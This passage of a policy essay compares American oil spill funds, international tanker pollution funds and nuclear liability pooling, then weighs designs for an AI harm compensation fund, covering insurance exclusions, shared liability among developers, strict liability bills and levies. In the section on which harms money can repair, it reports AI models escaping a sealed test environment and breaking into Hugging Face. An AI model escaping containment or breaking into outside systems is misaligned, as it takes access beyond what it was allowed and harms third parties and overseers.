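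The lapse of the tax does little harm in an ordinary year. The tax would have added about $500 million to the fund in 2020, according to an earlier Congressional Research Service estimate. But the fund earned $362 million in interest in fiscal 2024, more than it had been spending each year.

Renewing the tax would also do little for the victims of a catastrophic spill. The fund can pay at most $1.5 billion per spill, and it already has enough to pay that amount five times. A larger balance would help victims only if Congress also raised the limit.

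The fund's main strength is that it can provide money quickly. In August 2025, an explosion at the Smitty's Supply lubricant plant in Louisiana sent oil into nearby waterways. On 7 November the Office of Management and Budget (2025) released an advance for the continuing cleanup, which OpenOMB's *Oil Spill Recovery* lists as $75 million. Much of the federal government was shut down that day because Congress had not passed a budget, but the 1990 act had already authorised this kind of spending.

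### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers. The BP well beneath it leaked more than 100 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico over 87 days.

BP and its partners in the well owed the full cost of cleanup but only $75 million for everything else, unless one of the exceptions applied. The fund's limit was then $1 billion. In June 2010 Congress passed a special law to let the Coast Guard draw on the fund faster, because the normal emergency allowance was too small for a spill of this size.

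BP waived the $75 million limit and, after talks with the White House, agreed to put $20 billion into a trust for claims. It paid $5 billion in 2010, promised another $1.25 billion each quarter and pledged American assets as security for what it still owed. Most of the trust was therefore a promise at first, but the company making it had earned about $17 billion the year before. BP also suspended its dividend and sold assets to raise cash.

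The trust paid claims fairly quickly. Its first claims office paid out more than $6 billion to roughly 220,000 people and businesses in about 18 months.

BP and the other responsible companies eventually paid about $67 billion in 2018 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is more than three times the size of the trust and hundreds of times the damages limit. In 2014 a federal judge found that BP had been grossly negligent, so the limit would not have protected it anyway. But if victims had needed that ruling before they could collect, they would have waited more than four years.

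### If a small company had drilled the well

BP paid because it could afford to and had a large American business to protect. Many offshore operators are much smaller. Federal rules require them to show they can cover between $35 million and $150 million, depending on the size of the worst spill their facilities could cause.

About $10 billion of the $67 billion was penalties against BP, which leaves roughly $57 billion for cleanup, restoration and compensation. Suppose the operator had been worth $1 billion and had no wealthy partners. It would have spent everything it had on the cleanup and gone bankrupt, and the fund could have added $1 billion. Together they would have covered less than 4% of the $57 billion, and the rest would have fallen on taxpayers and on the people and places the oil damaged.

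Removing the damages limit would not have helped much in this case. The cleanup alone cost BP more than $14 billion, and a company worth $1 billion could not pay that even if it were legally liable for all of it. Unlimited liability would still give large companies a stronger reason to be careful. For small companies, the government would have to either require more financial assurance before drilling or let the fund pay more after a spill.

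### What Congress and the regulator changed

In July 2010 the House of Representatives passed a bill to abolish the damages limit for offshore wells, but the Senate did not pass it. The regulator could still adjust the limit for inflation. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2014) raised it for the first time since 1990, to $133.65 million. The limit later rose to $137.7 million, and in 2023 the bureau raised it to $167.8 million, the most the law allowed without new legislation, according to JPT's *BOEM Raises Liability for Oil Spills From Offshore Facilities*. Congress raised the fund's own limit in December 2022.

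| Limit for one spill | 1990 to 2010 | Since 2023 | 1990 amount in 2022 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages owed by an offshore operator | $75 million | $167.8 million | $167.8 million |
| Payments from the fund | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.2 billion |

Adjusted for inflation, the operator's limit is the same as in 1990 and the fund's limit is about a third lower. The worst offshore spill in American history did not lead to a real increase in either.

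A smaller case shows what can happen when the responsible company resists further cleanup. In 2004 Hurricane Ivan toppled a platform owned by Taylor Energy off Louisiana, and oil leaked from the site for more than 14 years. Taylor sold its oil and gas business in 2008 and from then on existed mainly to deal with the accident. It plugged nine wells and argued that nothing more could usefully be done. In 2018 the Coast Guard took over and hired a contractor, which began capturing the oil the next year. Taylor sued, and asked the oil spill fund to reimburse $353 million the company had already spent.

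The government was in a strong position because in 2008 it had made Taylor put about $666 million into a trust for decommissioning. Under a settlement announced in December 2021, Taylor gave up the $432 million still in the trust and paid another $43 million. Without the trust, the government would have been suing a company that had stopped producing oil 13 years earlier.

### Charging oil importers after a spill

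Most coastal countries, though not the United States, belong to the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which cover spills from tankers. These funds keep only a small reserve and collect most of their money after an accident.

The tanker's owner pays first, whether or not it was at fault, up to a limit based on the ship's size. It must carry insurance to cover this. The main fund, created under a 1992 treaty, then raises the total available to about $280 million. Some countries also belong to a supplementary fund that raises the total to about $1 billion. The treaties set these amounts in special drawing rights, a unit based on several major currencies, so their dollar values vary.

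Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pay into the fund in proportion to the amount they receive. If they received 1.5 billion tonnes in total, a spill that cost the fund £150 million would require 10 pence a tonne, and a refiner that received 10 million tonnes would pay £1 million. Refiners in India, Japan and South Korea are among the largest contributors, and they can still pay after a spill off Europe because it hardly affects their business.

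The fund can also pay when there is no shipowner to pursue. In February 2024 an overturned barge, the Gulfstream, leaked oil off Tobago. The barge had no known insurance and its owner did not come forward, so the fund bore the cost from the start.

Payment can still be slow. The tanker Prestige broke up off north-western Spain in 2002 and spilled about 63,000 tonnes of oil. The limit on compensation at the time was €171.5 million for all claims.

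| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2002 | The ship sinks |
| May 2003 | The fund decides to pay only 15% of each proven loss for the time being |
| December 2003 | It pays the Spanish government €57.6 million |
| March 2006 | It pays Spain another €56.4 million |
| December 2018 | Spain's Supreme Court settles the amount of the losses, at about €1.6 billion |
| April 2019 | The fund sends about €27 million to a Spanish court for distribution |

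The fund had to treat all claimants equally. Paying the first ones in full might have left nothing for the others, so it paid everyone a small percentage until it had a better idea of the total. The delay came mainly from a limit that was too low for the damage and from the Spanish courts, which took 16 years to decide how large the damage was, rather than from raising the money.

The €171.5 million was about 11% of the court's figure, though that figure includes some environmental and moral damages that the fund does not cover. Spain had compensated fishermen with public money much earlier and then claimed from the fund. The supplementary fund opened in 2005, too late to cover the Prestige spill.

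### How American reactor owners insure each other

When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers offered only $60 million of cover for a reactor accident. The government promised to pay up to $500 million more. From 1975, Congress gradually replaced that promise with a requirement that every reactor owner contribute after a large accident at any reactor.

Reactor owners must now buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owner of each large reactor owes an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) counts 95 reactors in the scheme, so these shares can total $15.0 billion. With a 5% surcharge and the private insurance, the total can reach about $16.3 billion, and the owners owe nothing beyond that.

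The owner of a reactor pays at most $24.7 million a year towards each accident. If an accident caused $10 billion of damage to the public, insurers would pay the first $500 million. The remaining $9.5 billion would come to $100 million for each reactor, paid in four full yearly instalments and a small fifth one. The industry would pay about $2.3 billion a year. For the largest accident the scheme covers, payments would last seven years.

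Once payments exceed 15% of the available money, a federal district court must approve a plan for prioritizing claims, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If the damage exceeds the industry's limit, Congress must consider whether to provide more money. The law sets out a procedure for this but no source of money.

Congress has extended the US nuclear liability scheme to 2065. Some writers, including Tran (2026) in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, have looked to nuclear liability for ways to compensate victims of AI.

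### What Three Mile Island tested

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to the largest claims the scheme has ever paid. Private insurers had $140 million available, and their staff were ready to help by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Adjusters gave evacuated families cash for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not use. Some did, returning several thousand dollars in total. The insurers also replaced lost wages for more than 600 people and families.

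The total, including legal costs, came to about $71 million, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The private insurance worked well, paying small, clear losses within days. But the accident used only about half of that cover, and most of its radioactive material stayed inside the plant.

No accident has required the other owners to contribute. Nobody knows how readily they would pay, how a court would rank thousands of claims against a limited sum, or what Congress would do if the money ran out.

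### Fukushima and the limits of the American scheme

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The government raised its estimate of the total cost to ¥23.4 trillion in December 2023, or about $160 billion at the time. Of this, ¥9.2 trillion was for compensation, ¥6.2 trillion for decontamination and storing contaminated soil, and ¥8 trillion for dismantling the reactors.

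Price-Anderson covers harm to the public but not repairs to the plant, so a fairer comparison leaves out the last item. The remaining ¥15.4 trillion was worth about $107 billion, and the American scheme's $16.3 billion would cover 15% of it. The Congressional Research Service calculates a higher limit of $47.8 billion for a similar disaster in the United States, because it counts each of the three reactors separately, but that would still cover less than half of the $107 billion.

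Insurance for cleaning up the site itself also falls short. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires $1.06 billion of coverage for stabilising and decontaminating a damaged plant, and only one insurer, a mutual of nuclear companies, provides it. Japan's estimate of the cost of dismantling the reactors is about 50 times that amount.

Japan did not limit the liability of the plant's owner, TEPCO, but the law required it to hold only ¥120 billion of cover. TEPCO could not pay the rest of the compensation, so the government set up a public body to finance it, took control of the company in 2012 and charged all of Japan's nuclear operators an annual contribution. These contributions were in effect a retrospective assessment, which Japan created only after the accident.

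The other operators were in a poor position to pay. By May 2012 every reactor in Japan had stopped, and most stayed shut for years. The companies had to buy fuel for other power stations while helping to pay for TEPCO's accident. They kept paying, partly because they could pass the cost on to electricity customers.

An American accident could have a similar effect. If regulators ordered reactors of the same design to close, some owners would lose their income in the year their first instalment was due. A company with 20 reactors could owe about $490 million a year. The NRC requires owners to show every year that they could raise one annual instalment for each reactor, but not to set aside the full $158 million.

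### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics argue that Price-Anderson subsidises nuclear power because owners do not have to insure against the worst accidents. The nuclear industry replies that nobody would build reactors without a limit on liability. Supporters add that victims get a reliable source of money and do not have to prove who was at fault after a severe release.

The critics are right that the scheme weakens the owner's financial reason to take care. In the $10 billion example, a company with one reactor would pay $100 million whether the accident happened at its own plant or someone else's, so it would bear 1% of the harm it caused. Insurance premiums don't make up much of the difference, since a single-reactor site paid an average of about $1.1 million in 2025 for the $500 million of private coverage.

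But owners stand to lose more than liability payments. A serious accident destroys a plant worth billions of dollars, and regulators can close an unsafe reactor before an accident. Shared liability may also make owners watch each other. After Three Mile Island, the American industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates its members' plants. The stronger motive was probably fear that another accident would shut every reactor, but shared liability also gave owners a reason to care about the least safe plant.

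Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. Dubin and Rothwell estimated it in 1990 at about $22 million a year for each reactor. Heyes and Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000. The first figure is more than 35 times the last, before adjusting for inflation. There have been too few severe accidents to show how likely they are or how much they would cost, so small changes in the assumptions have a large effect on the estimates.

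The industry's argument for limiting liability was strongest in 1957, when insurers would cover only a small part of the risk. It is weaker as a general rule, because Japan built its reactors without a limit and Germany kept running its own after abolishing the limit in 1985. But TEPCO's experience shows that unlimited liability does little for victims once the damage exceeds what a company owns. The American limit harms victims less than it appears to, since few owners could pay much more than the scheme already collects. Its more serious weakness is that careful and careless owners owe the same amount.

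### Cash in advance or a call afterwards

The three systems divide their money very differently between cash in hand and promises.

| | American oil spill fund | International oil funds | Price-Anderson assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held before an accident | $8.6 billion | A small reserve | Nothing |
| Most available for one accident | $1.5 billion | About $1 billion, including the shipowner's part | $15.8 billion |
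| Time to pay | Days for cleanup | Months to many years | Up to seven years |
| Main weakness | The limit for each spill | Low limits and long disputes | Owners may lose income after the accident |

Holding cash for a rare accident is expensive, while the assessments cost reactor owners almost nothing until one of them has an accident. Suppose the owners had to deposit the $15.0 billion in advance, and the fund earned 4 percentage points less than they could have earned by investing in their own businesses. They would lose $600 million a year, or $6.3 million per reactor, which is nearly six times the average premium for private insurance at a single-reactor site. Most of the money might sit unused for a century.

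Cash is much better in the first weeks. Evacuated families need somewhere to sleep, and cleanup crews have to start before anyone knows who is to blame or how much the damage will cost. Three Mile Island's insurers and the American oil spill fund could help immediately because they already had money and the authority to spend it. Neither needed to hold close to the full cost of a disaster to do this.

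The international oil funds face a fairly small risk that their contributors will also be unable to pay, because those contributors are spread across many countries. Reactor owners are much more exposed to each other's accidents. If the owners of a quarter of the reactors could not pay, the $15.0 billion would fall to about $11.3 billion just when it was needed. BP's trust depended on a single company, so the government asked for collateral.

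A government can shorten the wait by lending victims money against the future instalments. At 4% interest, seven years of instalments totalling $15.0 billion would repay a loan of about $13 billion made on the day of the accident. The government would then carry the risk that some owners fail before they finish paying.

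## Deciding what an AI harm fund would cover and who would pay

The oil and nuclear funds each cover one kind of accident. AI systems can cause many kinds of harm, from bad advice about an airline fare to a disaster that nobody survives, and money could make up for only some of them. A government would have to choose which harms to cover before it could work out how much to collect.

### Which harms money can repair

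Compensation works best for individual injuries and financial losses, because somebody can identify the victim and measure the loss. Air Canada had to pay a customer 812 Canadian dollars for its chatbot's bad advice, and the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to fraudsters who used AI to imitate its executives. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes both cases.

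Air Canada was easy to find and could pay, so a fund would have added nothing. A fund is more useful when the wrongdoer has disappeared, as fraudsters usually do, or has run out of money. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Character.ai, a chatbot company that several families had sued over harm to teenagers, had filed for bankruptcy by October 2026.

Money can also repair much of the damage from a large accident with a known cause, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a power network. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledged this five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The models did little lasting damage, but a similar attack on a hospital network could lead to thousands of claims at once. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI that it could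 claim under. It asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power for community defenses, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its report.

Harm spread thinly over millions of people is harder to compensate. Suppose a hiring model wrongly rejects a million applicants, costing them an average of $200 each, or $200 million in total. Few people would sue over $200, and an applicant can rarely prove that a fairer system would have led to a job. A class action can combine such claims, and one against the software company Workday is testing this for hiring discrimination. A fund could instead pay everyone in an affected group a standard amount. That would be cheaper than deciding a million cases, though some people would be paid for losses they didn't have.

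Compensation would be impossible after a catastrophe such as human extinction or the collapse of most governments, because there might be nobody left to pay and no courts or banks to handle the payments. The government can still discourage developers from taking such risks by charging them beforehand.

For example, suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe, and the government values the loss at $100 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion. A developer worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss from lawsuits is at most $10 million, even if a court survives to hear the case. If the government instead charges $1 billion before release, but only $500 million if the developer halves the risk, the developer has a reason to spend up to $500 million on halving it.

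The government would not need to save this money, because it could never pay it to victims. It could spend the money on prevention or use it to cut other taxes. It should keep the money out of the compensation fund's accounts, because counting it there would make the developers' other contributions look more adequate for ordinary accidents than they are. The main difficulty is agreeing on the figure of 1 in 100,000.

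### What insurers cover now

Most general business insurance policies predate the spread of generative AI and do not mention it, so they probably cover many AI losses. But more than 60 American property and casualty insurers have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage, and the news site The Information reported in April 2026 that regulators had approved over 80% of the requests, according to CSIS. W.R. Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because someone alleges that AI was used.

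Insurers may not use the exclusions they get approved. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to apply it. A table that CSIS reproduces from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, also makes coverage look worse than it is for a typical business. It marks about 80% of the 112 combinations of 14 AI risks and eight types of insurance as excluded, but a business needs only one policy to cover each risk. Product liability insurance, for instance, still covers physical injuries from faulty AI.

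Specialist insurers have started selling policies written for AI. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. Arup's loss would just fit within Armilla's limit. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025.

These sums are small compared with the claims developers already face. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, five times OpenAI's reported cover. According to CSIS, the payment came from Anthropic's own balance sheet. But Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company's insurance "didn't fully pay" for the settlement, so insurers may have contributed.

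Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It added that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list every conceivable risk in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Anthropic has no obvious reason to make its insurance sound worse than it is.

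*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that Anthropic also had about $131 billion on hand. That is slightly more than the $125 billion cost of Hurricane Katrina, so the company could in theory pay for one accident of that size. But it had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. If an accident bankrupted it, victims would have to share what was left with suppliers and other creditors.

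OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. A captive is better than a self-bond because it sets some money aside and can buy further cover from other insurers, but the rest of the protection still comes from the developer's own wealth.

Developers also use contracts to pass risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees from the previous 12 months, with an exception for intellectual property claims. A clinic that pays $20,000 a year for a model and faces a $5 million injury claim could recover only 0.4% of that amount from OpenAI. Large customers might negotiate better terms, but they have few other developers to choose from.

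### Why AI fails the insurers' test

CSIS explains insurers' caution with a test that Baruch Berliner of the reinsurer Swiss Re published in 1982. Five of its nine criteria concern whether an insurer can calculate a price: losses should be random, their frequency and average size should be predictable, the insurer should be able to bear the largest possible loss, and it should know roughly as much about the risk as the customer does. Two concern the market and require adequate premiums and acceptable coverage limits. The last two are that the insurance is legal and consistent with public policy.

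The Geneva Association applied the test to generative AI in 2025 and found that it failed three criteria, had trouble with five and passed one. Two of the failures were on the largest possible loss and the gap in information. CSIS describes the third as the average loss in its detailed discussion but as the frequency of losses in its list of findings. Insurers would struggle to estimate either. Losses and claims over false content from AI systems range from the 812 dollars Air Canada lost to a $110 million defamation claim against Google.

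The largest possible loss is a problem because one model can fail for many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If the losses are unrelated, the total will rarely exceed $130 million. If all the companies use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century.

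An insurer often cannot tell which AI models a company uses or how carefully its staff check the results. This leads to moral hazard, in which insured companies take less care, and to adverse selection, in which the riskiest companies are the most eager to buy insurance. If the insurer charges everyone an average price, careful companies leave, as they can from an optional bond pool.

A compulsory fund would solve some of these problems. Careful developers could not leave it, and it would not need to keep $10 billion in cash if it had the legal power to charge members after an accident. But it would still have to tell careful developers from careless ones.

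The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that insurers already pay some AI claims and expect a specialist market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about ordinary claims, since several insurers now compete for that business. Their argument is weaker for a failure that affects thousands of companies at once, because a market made up of $50 million policies could cover little of the loss.

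### Making rival developers pay the excess

Friedman proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other frontier developers should have to pay the rest. He calls this shared residual liability. American states use a similar arrangement for insurance, in which solvent insurers contribute when another fails.

Under this plan, each developer's share would depend on how risky it is. Friedman suggests estimating this from the computing power it uses, the number of parameters in its models (the values it adjusts in training) and its revenue from AI. Suppose an accident causes $200 billion of damage and the developer responsible can pay only $80 billion. Four other developers, with risk scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10, would split the remaining $120 billion in proportion to their scores, owing $48 billion, $36 billion, $24 billion and $12 billion. If the riskiest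 of the four had halved its score beforehand, it would have owed $30 billion instead of $48 billion. If such an accident had a 1% chance of happening each year, halving the score would save that developer an expected $180 million a year.

This improves on the American nuclear scheme, in which careful and careless reactor owners owe the same. But a developer could lower the suggested score only by using less computing power, building smaller models or selling less, so better safety testing would not change it. The formula would need a direct measure of safety to reward care as well as small size.

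One objection is moral hazard, since a developer may take more risks if its rivals will pay for the damage. Friedman's main answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which its rivals pay nothing until the responsible developer has paid all it can. He also argues that any remaining moral hazard would be useful, because developers that expect to pay for a reckless rival have a reason to restrain it.

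However, Friedman worries that a developer's bankruptcy could interrupt important safety work or put its technology into worse hands. He therefore considers starting the shared payments earlier, for example once the responsible developer has paid a fixed sum. If that sum were $20 billion, the developer in the example would lose $20 billion instead of $80 billion and have correspondingly less incentive to be careful. To restore some of that incentive, the fund could treat the other developers' payments as loans that the responsible developer must repay.

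A lower trigger may be unnecessary, because Peabody, Arch and Alpha all kept mining coal while they were bankrupt. A court could similarly take an AI developer from its shareholders and keep its researchers at work, although researchers, unlike a mine, can leave.

Developers would probably also struggle to monitor each other effectively, because they compete fiercely and guard their research, whereas reactor owners mostly sell electricity in separate regions. Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law so that developers can agree on safety practices. They might also set up a mutual to share the cost. Even then, a $48 billion bill could ruin some of them, especially if the accident had made customers and investors afraid of AI.

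### Strict liability for catastrophic harm

Friedman's plan works only if courts hold the first developer liable. On 24 July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill that would make this easier. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, which presented the bill, Tsalidis (2026) argued that developers of the most powerful models should face the same rule as other companies that do unusually dangerous work, and owe damages for a catastrophe however careful they had been.

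The bill, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, is for states to adopt. It counts harm as catastrophic if an AI model causes any of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- serious injury or illness in at least 500 people
- major disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months

Deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over 12 months. The bill could therefore cover some harm spread across many people, if the victims can show what caused it.

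The bill applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, a figure that each state could change. If several developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full damages from any one of them, as under Superfund. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the files that others need to run it, would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by other people's changes to the model.

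Cloud providers, universities and businesses that only use a model would be exempt from this liability, though victims could still sue them under other laws. The bill would also cancel contract terms that make customers pay a developer's damages.

Strict liability determines who owes the money but does not ensure that they can pay it. The model bill does not create a fund or require developers to buy insurance, so it does not solve the judgment-proof problem. The bill and Friedman's plan would work better together than separately.

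Kahn lists several objections to strict liability. One is that it might not work, and developers' limited wealth is a good reason to think so for the largest accidents. Another is that it could reduce open-source development. A developer cannot recall published weights or supervise everyone who modifies them, so five years of liability might deter it from publishing. Supporters could answer that this lack of control is what makes some releases dangerous. That answer is more convincing for models that can help with major cyberattacks than for less capable ones.

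Strict liability might also push AI companies into their customers' markets. If a developer is liable for how a hospital uses its AI, the developer may prefer to run the medical service itself and control how staff use the AI. The model bill limits this problem by applying only to catastrophes. A broader law could let developers recover money from careless customers.

### A federal backstop

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a government backstop but delay it until officials have better data on AI losses. The proposed structure comes from a July 2026 report by 37 authors from AIUC, other insurance companies, AI developers and research groups. Private insurers would pay about the first $500 million, and an industry-funded pool would then pay up to the low tens of billions. The federal government would pay only for losses above that. If the pool held $20 billion and an accident cost $60 billion,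 the government would pay $39.5 billion, or about two-thirds.

Price-Anderson has similar layers, but CSIS recognises that AI differs from nuclear power. Reactors stand at known sites under one regulator, whereas thousands of companies may build the same AI model into their own products. Somebody would have to decide whether these companies' losses came from a single failure. Congress would therefore need to define a qualifying event in advance and name an official to certify it. The drug company Merck and its insurers did not settle their dispute over about $1.4 billion of damage from a 2017 cyberattack until January 2024. They disagreed partly over whether the attack counted as an act of war.

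A government backstop is valuable to developers even if it is never used, which CSIS overlooks when it says an unused backstop would cost nothing. If there is a 1% chance each year that the government will have to pay $39.5 billion, the backstop is worth $395 million a year, and an insurer would charge more than that for it. Unless developers pay a fee, taxpayers are giving them free insurance. Waiting for better data would help the government set the fee, but if a catastrophe came first, it might have to improvise, as Japan did after Fukushima.

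### Paying without proof of fault

A no-fault fund would pay people who could show that an AI system had harmed them, even if nobody had been careless. The American vaccine injury program works this way, and it presumes that the vaccine caused any injury on an official list. The approach would suit small and medium losses, for which a lawsuit often costs more than the victim could win.

An AI list would be hard to write because a general-purpose model can be involved in almost any kind of loss, while the vaccine program covers a limited number of products with fairly well-known side effects. The fund could start with harms that computer records can confirm, such as an AI agent sending a customer's money to the wrong account. It would also need to raise a developer's contributions after successful claims, or developers would lose the incentive to prevent harm that lawsuits now give them.

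Germany has proposed something similar for copyright. In a paper to the European Commission dated 27 November 2026, it suggested that AI providers pay for AI-generated content that competes directly with human work (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output*). Collecting societies would distribute royalties to creators who allow training on their work, and other creators could negotiate their own licenses. The proposal does not specify how to calculate the fee or what counts as direct competition.

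### Limiting what developers owe

Some proposals would reduce developers' liability, including an Illinois bill that OpenAI has supported. An Ohio bill, still in committee in August 2026, would have the state license independent organisations to check AI systems. If a system passed, courts would presume that its developer was not liable for the kinds of harm the organisation had checked for. A victim could overcome this presumption only with strong evidence that the developer had engaged in intentional misconduct, misled the organisation or hidden a serious risk.

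The case for such limits is reasonable, because they would give developers a strong incentive to submit to outside checks and make their costs easier to predict. But checks can miss dangerous faults, and the victims would then have little chance of compensation from an honest developer.

Price-Anderson and the vaccine program also protect companies from lawsuits, but in return they give victims another source of money. Limiting AI developers' liability without a fund would shift losses to victims, so a state could likewise limit it only for developers that contribute to one.

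### American and European policy in December 2026

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks have both argued for this approach (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). But courts have few precedents for harm by AI agents, and it is unsettled whether the developer or the user should pay, or how much care each must legally take.

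Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's proposal, described in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu 2026), would make it easier for third parties such as Hugging Face to sue developers.

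Senate negotiators have also discussed a legal duty of care for AI companies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that their draft would override state AI laws, which could affect state liability bills. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills that include company liability, according to *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026). Those bills would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

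The European Union planned to combine the AI Act, which aims to prevent harm, with a directive that would have made it easier for victims to claim damages, but the European Commission withdrew the directive in 2025. A revised law on defective products now covers software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it. CSIS quotes the law professor Andrea Bertolini, who thinks the revision keeps the limits that made the old version largely ineffective.

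European politicians disagree about whether this is enough. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, said in October that the AI Act could deal with autonomous agents. Several members of the European Parliament replied that recent incidents had exposed gaps in the law, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). The Commission can fine developers under the AI Act, but the fines do not compensate victims.

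No dedicated AI harm fund appears to exist, and the plans reported in the news in the second half of 2026 had other purposes. One American bill would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, to fund jobs in areas such as construction and child care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). In Australia, AI companies suggested a fund for creative workers while seeking changes to copyright law (So, *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*, 2026). China is building a reserve to support insurance for AI and other technologies, mainly to speed up their adoption.

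### Who should pay, and on what basis

Developers should be the main contributors to a fund for large accidents, because there are few of them, they decide how to train and test their models, and one fault in a model can reach all of their customers. Companies that deploy AI know more about how people use it and can prevent many smaller harms, so they should keep paying for those, as Air Canada did. They are less suited to paying into the fund, because they can rarely inspect the model and collecting a levy from millions of small businesses would be expensive.

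A fee on buyers of AI chips or computing power would raise money before a developer had sold anything. It would be easy to collect if a few suppliers handled most purchases. The international oil funds similarly charge large importers. But scientists and others whose work carries little risk would also pay the fee, and developers could avoid it by renting computers abroad.

The government would also have to choose what to measure.

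| Basis of the charge | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | Companies already record it | It misses models that developers are testing or give away |
| Computing power | It applies before a model goes on sale | Better methods can produce dangerous models with less computing |
| Tokens | It rises with use | It treats translation and hacking alike |
| Measured risk | It rewards safer developers | Developers hold much of the information |

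A 1% charge on revenue would have collected $168 million from Anthropic for the third quarter of 2026, based on the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz reports. It would collect nothing for a model that has not gone on sale, even though such a model can cause harm. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

The basis for the charge also affects how much developers gain from making their models safer. Suppose a developer's models cause an expected $200 million of harm a year, and $50 million of extra testing would halve it. A charge on revenue stays the same if the developer runs the tests. A charge on computing power goes up if it covers the computing that the tests use. A charge equal to the expected harm falls by $100 million, so the developer saves $50 million overall by testing.

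Risk measurements are not yet reliable. If they were, it would be best to base the charge on them alone. For now, a fund could start with a basic charge on revenue, plus a minimum based on computing power for developers that sell little. It could then adjust the total for measured risk, at first by no more than half in either direction. For example, a developer with a basic charge of $200 million could save up to $100 million by proving that its models were safer, but a mistaken risk score could not reduce its bill below $100 million.

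## Setting the amount when risk estimates differ by orders of magnitude

A charge on revenue or computing power divides the cost among developers, but the government still has to set the total. It can correct its estimate of ordinary claims as claims come in. For a $100 billion loss that has never happened, it has to rely on forecasts, and forecasts by informed people can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

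### How far the forecasts differ

The most detailed forecasts concern epidemics that people cause, perhaps with help from AI. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

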